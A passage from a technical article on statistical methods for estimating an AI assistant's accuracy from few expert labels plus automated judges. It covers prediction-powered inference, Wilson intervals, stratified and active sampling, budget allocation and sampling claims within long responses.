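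These results concern validity. Xu and Sun note that the gain in precision from PPI++ is often small or negligible in practice. Arawjo found that worthwhile gains begin at a *ρ*² of about 0.4, where the estimate is as precise as one from about 1.5 times as many labels, and advises against using the judge at all below 0.2. By that rule, the flag in the running example, at 0.163, isn't worth using. The rule seems too strict for a team that already has 20,000 flags and 400 labels, since it gains the equivalent of 76 extra labels for free. The rule makes more sense for a team that would have to build and run a judge to get that gain, or that has too few labels to estimate the weight well.

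### Intervals from small samples

All the margins so far use the normal approximation, which works well with 400 labels but poorly with 15. If experts find 14 of 15 responses correct, the usual formula gives 93% plus or minus 13 points, so the interval extends past 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each possible accuracy instead of at the observed share, then including every accuracy within 1.96 of its standard errors of that share. For 14 out of 15, it runs from 70% to 99%. For 288 out of 400, it runs from 67.4% to 76.2%, almost the same as the interval from the usual formula.

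Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy with fewer than 100 labels, and warns against the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all of the simulations. In a test with real data, which compared pairs of prompts on repeated samples of 20 support tickets, intervals from the common percentile bootstrap contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of 95%, and those from a version meant to be an improvement contained it 82% of the time.

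Each corrected estimate needs its own expert labels. Arawjo's software reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 labels, and the paper advises at least 30 for each system. Rogan-Gladen needs more because it estimates specificity only from the wrong responses. Thirty labeled responses from the assistant in the running example would include only about eight wrong ones, so the margin of error for specificity would be more than 30 percentage points.

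Perfect agreement in a small sample makes PPI's margin of error too narrow. If the flag matches all 30 labels, PPI gives an estimate of 80% with a margin of 0.6 points, as if the flag could never be wrong. Yet a flag that errs on 5% of responses would match all 30 labels about a fifth of the time. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one wrong response that passes and one correct response that fails. The estimate stays at 80%, and the margin widens to a more believable 9 points.

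### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

When labels are scarce, a team may still know rough bounds on its judge's sensitivity and specificity, but these bounds alone are a weak substitute for labels. If sensitivity is between 0.90 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.30 and 0.50, a pass rate of 80% is compatible with any model accuracy from 40% to 75%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, find the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make all the labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within set limits. These limits can come from outside knowledge, but the researchers use 75% intervals for the two rates, estimated from the labels, which narrow as labels accumulate.

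In the running example, the limits would be roughly 0.90 to 0.93 for sensitivity and 0.38 to 0.48 for specificity. The best-fitting values without limits, 0.91 and 0.46, already fall within these ranges, so the method would return 71.1%, the same as tuned PPI. The limits matter when a small sample yields implausible error rates. They then reduce the variance but add some bias, which grows if the true rates lie outside the limits.

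Across simulated and real tasks, the method cut the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by at most about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that sets separate limits for responses grouped by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. An unbiased method is still the safer choice for a release decision that depends on a valid interval.

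Jain and colleagues instead used human labels for five other models' feedback to estimate each judge's error rates and each new model's accuracy together. The largest error in a predicted accuracy was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. But the labelling took about 200 hours, and the method assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology comparison.

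Without expert labels, a team can't estimate accuracy, but it may be able to rank systems. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that a pass/fail judge ranks systems correctly, given enough responses, if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. With three or more grades, having the same error rates for every system doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. They suggest repeating the ranking under different assumptions about the judge's quality. When they tested five benchmarks, some rankings held up, such as those on GPQA's science questions, but others, such as those on Omni-MATH's mathematics problems, did not.

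### Choosing a method

Before choosing a formula, a team should compare the proxy's pass rates on labelled and unlabelled responses. A gap much larger than chance would produce suggests that the labelled responses aren't a random sample, in which case collecting more labels would help more than changing the formula.

| Situation | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, *ρ*² below about 0.2 | Labels alone, or tuned PPI if the proxy scores already exist | Whether the narrower margin is worth the extra work |
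| Random labels, *ρ*² of 0.2 or more | Tuned PPI | That nobody adjusted the proxy using these labels |
| Score with a curved relation to correctness | Calibrate the score, then PPI | Cross-fitted residuals |
| Fewer than about 30 labels | Labels alone, with a Wilson interval | That the margin is narrow enough for the decision |
| Few labels, reliable knowledge of the judge's error rates | Maximum likelihood with bounds | How far the estimate moves when the bounds change |
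| Old labels, new mix of questions, same assistant | Rogan-Gladen | *J*, and a few new labels to confirm the error rates |
| Comparison of two systems | Tuned PPI with separate labels for each | *J* for each system |
| No labels | Ranking only, with a pass/fail judge | Whether the order survives different assumptions about the judge |

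## Choosing which responses to send to experts

Most of the estimates in the previous section require a random sample, but teams often send experts the responses that look worst, because those contain the most errors. Suppose the company in the running example had experts label only responses that fail the flag. They would find about 33% of them correct, compared with 72% in the random sample of 400. Reporting 33% as the assistant's accuracy would understate it by more than half. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) wouldn't correct this. It would add the flag's average error on the labelled responses (33 points, because a fail counts as 0) to the 80% pass rate, giving an estimated accuracy of 113%. Labelling more responses that fail the flag would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

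A team can still send experts some types of responses more often than others, as long as it decides in advance how likely each response is to be selected and uses those probabilities in the estimate.

### Known sampling probabilities

The sampling probability of a response is the known chance that the team sends it to an expert. Say the company picks 200 of its 16,000 passing responses and 200 of its 4,000 failing ones at random, so the probabilities are 1/80 and 1/20. At the rates in the running example, experts would find about 161 of the passing responses and 67 of the failing ones correct, or 57% of the 400. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this figure by dividing each label by its response's sampling probability:

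estimate = (1/*N*) × sum of (label / sampling probability) over the labelled responses

Here *N* is 20,000. Each correct passing response counts 80 times and each correct failing response counts 20 times, so the estimate is (161 × 80 + 67 × 20) / 20,000, or 71.1%. The estimate is unbiased because a response with a 1-in-80 chance of selection counts 80 times if the team selects it and not at all otherwise, so on average it contributes its own label.

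Landesberg and Narayan list two conditions for this kind of correction. Every response must have some chance of being labelled, and that chance may depend on the prompt, the response and the judge's score, but not otherwise on whether the response is correct. Labelling only the responses users complain about breaks both conditions, because responses without complaints have no chance of being labelled and users complain more about wrong answers. The company could instead draw one random sample from the responses with complaints and another from those without.

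The formula works well when the team fixes the number of labels in each group. If it instead makes a separate random decision for each response, with a 2% chance of a label, the number of labels varies from one sample to the next. That nearly doubles the margin of error, from 4.4 points to 8.2. Including a proxy score removes most of this extra noise:

estimate = average over all responses of [score + (label − score) / sampling probability]

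The second term is zero for unlabelled responses. If every response has the same sampling probability, this is essentially ordinary PPI. With the calibrated flag as the score, the margin is back to 4.0 points.

Some teams skip the correction and replace the proxy's verdict with the expert's wherever they have one. In the running example, this would give 79.8%, because 98% of the verdicts would still come from the flag. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested the practice on 37 text-annotation tasks from social science. When human and model labels were mixed without a correction, 30% to 40% of the tests for a difference between groups found one that wasn't there. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%. Corrected estimates brought false findings down to the intended rate but missed more real differences.

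### Strata and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the team divides the responses into groups called strata before labelling, for example by topic or score band. It then draws a random sample from each stratum, calculates the accuracy in each, and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of all responses. Using the flag's two values as strata gives the same 71.1% as tuned PPI.

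The simplest way to divide 400 labels is in proportion to size, which gives 320 to passing responses and 80 to failing ones. Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the labels vary within each stratum:

labels for a stratum = total labels × (share × spread) / (sum of share × spread over all strata)

The spread is the standard deviation of the labels, which for yes/no labels is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)). It is largest at 50% accuracy, where each label is hardest to predict.

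| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.333 |
| Spread | 0.396 | 0.471 |
| Share × spread | 0.317 | 0.094 |
| Labels, proportional | 320 | 80 |
| Labels, Neyman | 308 | 92 |

The margin of error is 4.04 points with proportional allocation and 4.03 with Neyman allocation, a difference that about two more labels would make up. Giving each stratum 200 labels would raise the margin to 4.6 points, which is larger than the 4.4 points from a simple random sample.

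The company doesn't need to stratify in advance to get a margin of 4.0, because tuned PPI achieves it with the 400 random labels. Stratifying in advance matters more for small samples and for rare groups, since a random sample might include very few responses from a rare group.

Neyman allocation gains little here because the spread hardly changes over a wide range of accuracies. It is 0.40 at an accuracy of 80% and 0.50 at 50%, and falls steeply only as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The gain is therefore large when a proxy can separate out a big group of responses that are almost all correct. Suppose 90% of another assistant's responses are in a stratum with 99% accuracy and the other 10% are in one with 50%. Neyman allocation would give the small stratum 143 of the 400 labels, compared with 40 under proportional allocation. The margin would be 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for proportional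 allocation and 2.3 for a simple random sample. Achieving the same 1.4-point margin would take about 700 labels with proportional allocation and 1,140 with simple random sampling.

Stratifying by topic usually improves precision less than one might expect. In the earlier medical example, where passing responses were much less accurate on medicine than on other topics, splitting them by topic would improve precision only as much as adding about 13 labels. A team that needs a separate estimate for medicine should still stratify by topic, and may have to label more medical responses than Neyman allocation would assign.

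### Stratified PPI

Once responses are stratified by the flag, PPI can't improve the estimate further, because every response in a stratum has the same flag. A finer score can still help, since it can vary within a stratum. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) calculate a tuned PPI estimate for each stratum, with a separate proxy weight for each, and average the estimates by the strata's shares. Their best allocation follows Neyman's rule, but uses the spread of the label minus the weighted proxy score instead of the spread of the label itself. A stratum therefore gets more labels if the proxy leaves more of the variation unexplained.

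They prove that, in large samples with proportional allocation, stratifying never makes the estimate less precise than PPI++ with the same weight. The two are equally precise only if the accuracy and the average proxy score are both the same in every stratum. In their simulations, stratifying helped substantially when the proxy's bias or noise differed between two strata. In those cases, PPI++ without strata was barely better than using the labels alone.

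On real data, Fisch and colleagues sorted responses into ten equal groups by the judge's score. For one task, they estimated how often summaries were fully supported by their source documents. Stratified PPI with 300 human ratings was about as precise as 600 human ratings without a judge. Part of that gain comes from PPI itself, since PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval by at most about 10% on this task, compared with at most about 20% for stratified PPI.

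The ideal allocation depends on the spread within each stratum, which is unknown before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues estimated it from the judge's confidence. This clearly helped on a set of galaxy images but helped less on two language tasks. Badly calibrated confidence wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because the formula still weights each stratum by its true share.

### Active sampling and its failures

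Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024, takes the same idea down to single responses. Each response gets its own sampling probability, and the best one is proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error on responses like it:

sampling probability ∝ √(expected squared difference between label and score)

For a calibrated score *s*, the expected squared difference is *s*(1 − *s*). A response with a score of 0.5 should therefore be about 2.3 times as likely to get a label as one with 0.95, and five times as likely as one with 0.99. If the only score is the calibrated flag, this rule gives the Neyman allocation of 308 and 92.

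The method depends on knowing where the proxy is likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) explains that the variance of the estimate contains the proxy's squared error divided by the sampling probability, so a large error on a response with a tiny probability greatly increases the variance. Suppose one of 20,000 responses has a score near 1 and a sampling probability of 1 in 1,000, and an expert finds it wrong. That label alone lowers the estimate by 1,000/20,000, or 5 percentage points. If the sample contains no such errors, the estimate is too high and its interval too narrow.

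Mixing active with uniform sampling limits the damage from an overconfident judge. In this made-up example, a judge gives half of the responses a 99% chance of being correct and the other half a 50% chance. The last column assumes that the judge is overconfident and that the true accuracies of the two halves are 80% and 64%.

| Sampling | Labels (99% group / 50% group) | Margin if the judge is right | Margin if the judge is overconfident |
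|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 200 / 200 | 3.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Active | 66 / 334 | 2.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Half of each | 133 / 267 | 3.1 points | 4.5 points |

With the overconfident judge, active sampling is only as precise as dividing about 250 labels proportionally. The mixture keeps about two thirds of the possible gain and avoids most of the possible loss.

Li and colleagues use data to choose the mixture of uniform and active sampling. They first label a random batch, fit a model that predicts the size of the proxy's errors, and calculate the variance that each mixture would give. Because this model may also be wrong, they choose the mixture that does best in the worst case, assuming the model's predictions are off by no more than a set amount. With large samples and good error estimates, the result is at least as precise as uniform or active sampling alone.

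The researchers tested the method on a survey about approval of a US presidential candidate's messaging. Active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling when the first batch was small, but gradually overtook uniform sampling as the batch grew. It also often gave wide intervals on three text-labelling tasks where GPT-4o's stated confidence set the sampling probabilities, because overconfident answers were very unlikely to be sampled. The robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative, and sometimes much better than both. It depends on the size of the assumed error, which the researchers set by cross-validation.

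### Does active sampling beat a constant rate?

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) seems to contradict the case for active sampling. Sfyraki and Wang reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same survey data. The original method gave equal weight to active and uniform sampling, but putting all the weight on uniform sampling made the intervals slightly narrower. On three other datasets, uniform sampling was about as good as the mixture and often better.

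They also prove that when a rule sets the sampling probability without looking at the current response, the best choice is to label at a constant rate, as high as the budget allows. Past uncertainty estimates therefore don't help such a rule. The result doesn't count against active sampling, which looks at each response before deciding.

The experiments give more direct evidence about active sampling. Over 50 repetitions on each of four datasets, a rule that quickly settled on a constant rate gave intervals about as wide as the active mixture's, and marginally narrower on two datasets. Both gave narrower intervals than a baseline called "uniform sampling", but that baseline kept its prediction model fixed, while the other two retrained theirs as labels came in. Its wider intervals therefore don't show whether choosing which items to label helps.

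These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because active sampling has little to gain on most yes/no labels. The most it can achieve over uniform sampling with the same scores is roughly

gain in effective labels = average of *s*(1 − *s*) / (average of √(*s*(1 − *s*)))²

where *s* is the calibrated score. If scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the result is 1.08. Perfect knowledge of every response's chance of being correct would then be worth only 8% more labels, or an interval about 4% narrower. Small errors in the uncertainty estimates could easily cancel that. For the flag in the running example, the result is 1.005, while for the assistant with strata at 99% and 50% accuracy it is 1.74. A team can calculate this number before it decides. Below about 1.1, proportional strata are simpler and nearly as good. A high number is worth acting on only if held-out labels confirm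 that the high-scoring responses really are almost all correct.

Active selection can gain far more when results from many older models are available. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed bank of questions. The method uses older models' results on the same questions to predict the new model's chance of answering each one correctly. It then picks questions whose answers are uncertain or would reveal most about the model's abilities, and updates its predictions after each answer. The resulting confidence intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with up to five times as many questions.

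That figure combines two benefits, because the predictions are also used in the estimate itself, as scores are in PPI. The researchers compiled data on more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. Few companies have similar data for live traffic, where most questions are new. A company that runs every version of its assistant on the same test questions could build a smaller dataset of this kind.

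### A judge's ignorance and experts' disagreement

A judge may be uncertain about a response because the judge lacks the relevant knowledge or because experts themselves would disagree. An expert label helps in the first case, but in the second even many labels won't settle the question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts agreed with each other much less often on texts on which language models disagreed. Sending experts every response that judges disagree about would therefore include many that experts also disagree about.

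*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the components of a judge's uncertainty by treating its prediction as a small number of expert labels. Suppose the judge predicts an even split between "correct" and "wrong" for two responses, and past labels show that its predictions are worth about five expert labels each. The first response has no expert labels, so its total evidence is 5. The second already has ten, also evenly split, so its total is 15. Both are estimated at 50%, but one more "correct" label would move the first to 58% and the second only to 53%, so the label is more useful for the first.

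Lail tested whether the method distinguishes ignorance from disagreement by having the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The method's estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die and 15 when the description was detailed and the predictions were almost exact.

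A second test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Each method picked a tenth of the pairs for more labels, and Lail measured how much closer the estimates came to the full distribution of human labels.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Total uncertainty of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

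Ranking pairs by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as ranking by ignorance, with an interval for the difference of −6.3 to 7.1. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all of the pairs, so the estimates of ignorance mostly reflected how many labels each pair already had. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive. For now, a team that collects several labels per response can start with the responses that have the fewest labels.

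This advice is for improving the verdict on individual responses. When the goal is to estimate average accuracy and each response gets one label, responses that experts are likely to disagree on should have a higher chance of being sampled. Their labels are hard to predict, and the formula for active sampling includes that variation along with the judge's mistakes. Sending experts fewer of these responses would make the estimate less precise, and leaving them out altogether would mean that it no longer covered all of the assistant's responses.

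### Splitting a budget between labels and scores

So far, the proxy scores have been free. If each score costs money, for example because a large model has to grade the response, the team also has to decide how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of the scored responses should also get an expert label:

share to label = √[(score cost / label cost) × *E* / (*V* − *E*)]

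*V* is the variance of the labels and *E* is the average squared difference between score and label. If *E* is at least *V* × label cost / (label cost + score cost), the team should spend its whole budget on labels and buy no scores.

By this rule, the raw flag in the running example is not worth buying at any price, because it disagrees with the experts on 22% of responses, so *E* is 0.22 and *V* is 0.202. Calibration lowers *E* to 0.169. At the rates that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking a response of 11 claims costs about $28. If a flag cost 1% of that, or 28 cents, the best share of responses to send to experts would be √(0.01 × 0.169 / 0.033), or about 23%. A budget of $10,000 would then buy 1,508 flags and 342 labels, which together give an estimate as precise as 391 labels alone would. Spending it all on labels would buy 357, so the flags raise the effective number of labels by just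 under 10%.

The company has labels for only 2% of its scored responses. That share would be best if a flag cost about a fifth of a cent, but at 28 cents a flag, the company would have bought far too many. Since it already has the flags, it should spend any new money on labels. Landesberg and Narayan's large test also supports adding labels. They had reference grades for 5% of the responses, and about 90% of the variance in their estimates came from having so few grades to calibrate with. Additional cheap scores could not have reduced that part of the variance.

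Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best active sampling rule for a given budget. The probability of sending a response to an expert rises in proportion to the proxy's expected error, and once that error passes a threshold, experts label every response. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena comparisons. Active sampling reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using expert labels alone. However, the "expert" was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the proxy was a smaller model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so the savings with real experts would probably be smaller.

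Most of that saving came from using the proxy at all. Actively choosing which responses to label improved little on labeling at the best constant rate, both in this test and in one with human labels for question answering. The gain from active selection was largest when the researchers kept only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the proxy. An ideal rule based on the proxy's actual errors would often have done much better, so the estimates of uncertainty were again the weak point. The improvement was smaller when the researchers had to use 200 labels to set up the rule. The constant rate improved substantially on labels alone in all of their experiments.

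### Designs for different purposes

The best sample for estimating accuracy is a poor one for finding errors, so a team should decide what the labels are for before it draws them. These are three ways to use 400 labels on the company's 20,000 responses:

| Purpose | Passing / failing responses to label | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate accuracy | 320 / 80 | Margin of 4.0 points |
| Train a calibrator | 200 / 200 | Margins of 5.5 points for passing responses and 6.5 for failing ones |
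| Find failures | 0 / 400 | About 267 errors |

A calibrator needs enough labels at every score, including rare ones. With 80 labels, the estimated accuracy of failing responses has a margin of error of about 10 points, which falls to 6.5 with 200 labels. For a composite score with many values, the team can sample equal numbers of responses from each score band and then add labels near any threshold it plans to use. Oversampling by score doesn't distort the calibration curve, which describes accuracy at each score separately. But the sample's average accuracy, 57%, doesn't represent all 20,000 responses, so the team has to estimate overall accuracy by applying the curve to every response and averaging the results. If the sampling also depends on something the calibrator doesn't use, such as user complaints, the team has to fit the calibrator with inverse-probability weights.

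To find failures, experts should start with the lowest scores and the complaints. They would find about 267 errors in 400 failing responses, compared with about 116 in a random sample of 400. But an estimated 3,120 of the assistant's 5,790 errors are in passing responses, so reviewing only failing responses would miss them. These errors may also be more serious, because the company has no other warning of them. The company should therefore also send experts a random sample of passing responses.

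One sample can both estimate accuracy and include the responses most likely to be wrong if the company gives those responses a sampling probability of 1. Experts could label the 100 lowest-scoring responses, plus 300 drawn from the remaining 19,900 in proportion to the size of each stratum. In the accuracy estimate, each of the 100 would count once and each of the 300 about 66 times. The margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points instead of 4.0.

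## Choosing which claims within a response to check

Even after choosing which responses to send to experts, a team may be unable to have everything in them checked. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check AI-written research reports in their own specialties. One report could contain hundreds of claims, and one hard claim could take hours to check. It therefore makes sense to check long responses one claim at a time against specific evidence.

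### Splitting a response into claims

Most systems use a language model to do the splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built one called Claimify, which processes each sentence in three stages:

1. Selection drops sentences that state nothing checkable and trims opinion from the rest. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the numbers are checkable but "iconic" isn't.
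2. Disambiguation looks for wording with more than one meaning and tries to settle it from the question and the nearby text. If readers would probably still disagree, Claimify discards the sentence.
3. Decomposition turns what remains into separate claims and puts any inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

Claims that lose their context can get the wrong label. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. Given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5%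 to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and search engine. Some of those differences may come from the searches finding different pages.

Splitters also differ in what they count as a claim. This table compares four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. People judged that 63% of the sentences in these answers contained a factual claim.

| Method | Claims extracted | Factual sentences missed | Other sentences split anyway | Claims that follow from the text |
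|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 6% | 12% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 32% | 2% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 0.5% | 94% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 0.4% | 97% | 89.1% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers, so a team has to keep the same splitter when it compares claim accuracy over time. It should also count the sentences that the splitter discards, since a vague sentence can still mislead a reader. (GPT-4o judged whether claims followed from the text, and disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80.)

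Duplicate claims make one error count several times. Metropolitansky and Larson removed 452 of 73,681 claims because they repeated another claim from the same sentence. A long report may also state a fact in its introduction and again in its conclusion, and checking for duplicates only within each sentence would miss that repetition.

A model that splits a response into claims can hide an error by correcting it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes models that replace a statement in the text with what they remember, so the extracted claim contradicts the text. This affected only 0.2% to 0.5% of claims under neutral instructions and was mainly a problem when the prompt allowed corrections. Checking the claims by hand takes little effort. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims, which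 found one that misstated the response and 13 that needed more context.

If a response is split too little, a checker may accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only one, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports. Finer splitting doesn't reliably help, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that studies of its effect conflict. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling whole sentences. They labelled a sentence contradicted if any part was contradicted, inconclusive if no part was contradicted but at least one was unsettled, and supported otherwise.

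### Sampling by importance and risk

Huang and colleagues checked 40 claims per report, chosen to include the most important ones and those most likely to be wrong:

1. Rate each claim's importance from 5 to 1. A 5 is essential to the report's main conclusion, a 4 is key evidence for it, a 3 is useful support, a 2 is minor background, and a 1 is irrelevant or redundant.
2. Set a quota for each level, for example 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% and 0%. For 40 claims, that is 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0.
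3. Run an automatic checker. Claims that it supports get a weight of 1, and those it doesn't support or is unsure about get a higher weight.
4. If a level has too few claims to fill its quota, share the spare checks among the other levels.
5. Draw claims at random within each level, with chances proportional to their weights.

The resulting labels are good for finding serious errors and for testing automatic checkers on difficult, central claims, which is how Huang and colleagues used them. The labels don't give a report's error rate. Excluding errors the researchers planted, 27% of the claims in their test set were unsupported, but the sampling favoured suspect claims.

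Suppose a report contains 200 equally important claims. An automatic checker marks 40 as suspect, of which 20 are wrong, and accepts the other 160, of which 16 are wrong. The true error rate is 36/200, or 18%. If claims are sampled in proportion to their weight, with a weight of 4 for suspect claims and 1 for accepted claims, both groups have a total weight of 160, so a sample of 20 would contain about 10 from each.

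| | Claims | Checked | Found wrong | Each check represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 40 | 10 | 5 | 4 claims | 20 |
| Accepted | 160 | 10 | 1 | 16 claims | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 6 | | 36 |

Experts find 6 errors in 20 claims, or 30%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimate to 18%, but it is still rough. It would have been 10% if the 10 accepted claims had included no errors, and 26% if they had included two.

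Importance quotas make reweighting harder. Level 1 gets no checks, so reweighting can't estimate its error rate. Level 2 would get one of the 20 checks, and if it contained 80 of the 200 claims, that one label would change the overall estimate by 40 percentage points. The exact chance of selecting each claim is also hard to calculate, because every draw changes the total weight of the remaining claims. A team that wants an error rate should instead fix the number of checks in each group beforehand and give every group several.

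Checking only the suspect claims biases the estimate the other way, toward too few errors. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had a language model label claims, then reviewed by hand only those it marked false or unverifiable. Those labels were right only about 40% of the time, so the review was worthwhile. But about 10% of the "true" labels, which the review left out, were also wrong. If experts checked only the 40 suspect claims in the invented report, they would find 20 errors, and the team would report an error rate of 10% instead of 18%.

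Keeping only the cases that are easy to label is also risky. For the benchmark *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), two language models labelled every claim in about 6,400 short responses, and the researchers kept the 4,873 responses on which the models agreed completely. This makes the labels more reliable but removes disputed cases, and a response with more claims has more chances to be dropped.

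### Where errors fall

Opening sentences are quick to check, but they are usually more accurate than the rest. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, 97.1% of claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with 92.0% in the second. A team that checked only first sentences would find an error rate of 2.9%, less than a third of the 9.2% in the remaining text. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors concentrate near the end of long summaries.

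Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) with prompts that each asked for five facts about one topic. Accuracy fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Almost all the models did better when asked the same questions one at a time, so combining the questions seems to reduce accuracy. The later questions may also have covered more obscure details, since a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles.

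Accuracy was also higher after four correct answers in a row (57%) than after three wrong ones (24%). The researchers conclude that errors cascade, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly familiar, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being correct. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance is 24%. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which a false first sentence hardly affected the rest of the biography, also suggests that cascading errors are not the main cause.

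A team should sample claims from the beginning, middle and end of a response. It should also always check the main answer, which is often in the opening sentence, but count it separately. Checking only claims with citations can leave out many claims. In the reports that *DEER* (2025) evaluated, 37.5% of the checkable claims had no citation marker.

The order of checking matters too. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but less well after that. If experts always work from top to bottom, they could tire and miss errors near the end or mark correct claims as wrong. Shuffling the claims while keeping the full response available for context avoids this.

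### Claims from the same response

Claims from one response tend to be right or wrong together, because they share a topic, a question and often a source. Ten claims from one response therefore reveal less about an assistant than ten claims from ten responses. The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate from grouped data divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation from the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965) for groups of equal size:

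design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × within-response correlation

Here *m* is the number of claims checked per response. The within-response correlation is the share of the variance in claim labels that comes from differences between responses. If experts check 10 claims in each of 40 responses and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 claims give about as much information as 400/2.8, or about 143, independent claims. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error would be 4.9 points, compared with 2.9 if all 400 claims were independent.

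| Responses | Claims checked in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 80 | 5 | 1.8 | 222 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.8 | 143 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.8 | 83 |

Checking more claims in the same 40 responses could never raise the total above 200. But one claim per response isn't always the best choice, because the expert has to read each new response and find its sources. The number of claims per response that gives the most precision for a given amount of work is

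*m* = √[(time to start a response / time to check a claim) × (1 − correlation) / correlation]

If starting to check a new response takes as long as checking four claims, and the correlation in correctness between claims in the same response is 0.2, the best number of claims to check per response is √(4 × 0.8/0.2) = 4.

A team can estimate the within-response correlation from how much accuracy varies between responses in a pilot. With 10 claims per response and 90% accuracy overall, the standard deviation of accuracy across responses would be about 9.5 points if there were no correlation, and about 16 points if the correlation were 0.2. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between the errors of neighbouring claims, but they first subtracted each response's own average, which removes the differences between responses that the design effect depends on. In the invented example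 of familiar and obscure topics, the within-response correlation is 0.17, even though no answer affects another.

*Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a medical benchmark, calculates a Wilson confidence interval after dividing the number of observations by the design effect. Huang and colleagues instead calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole reports, keeping the claims in each one together. They had only 15 reports, so their intervals may still be too narrow. Neither adjustment is needed to estimate a single report's accuracy from a random sample of its claims, but that estimate is weak evidence of how accurate the assistant's other reports are.

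### From claim labels to a response label

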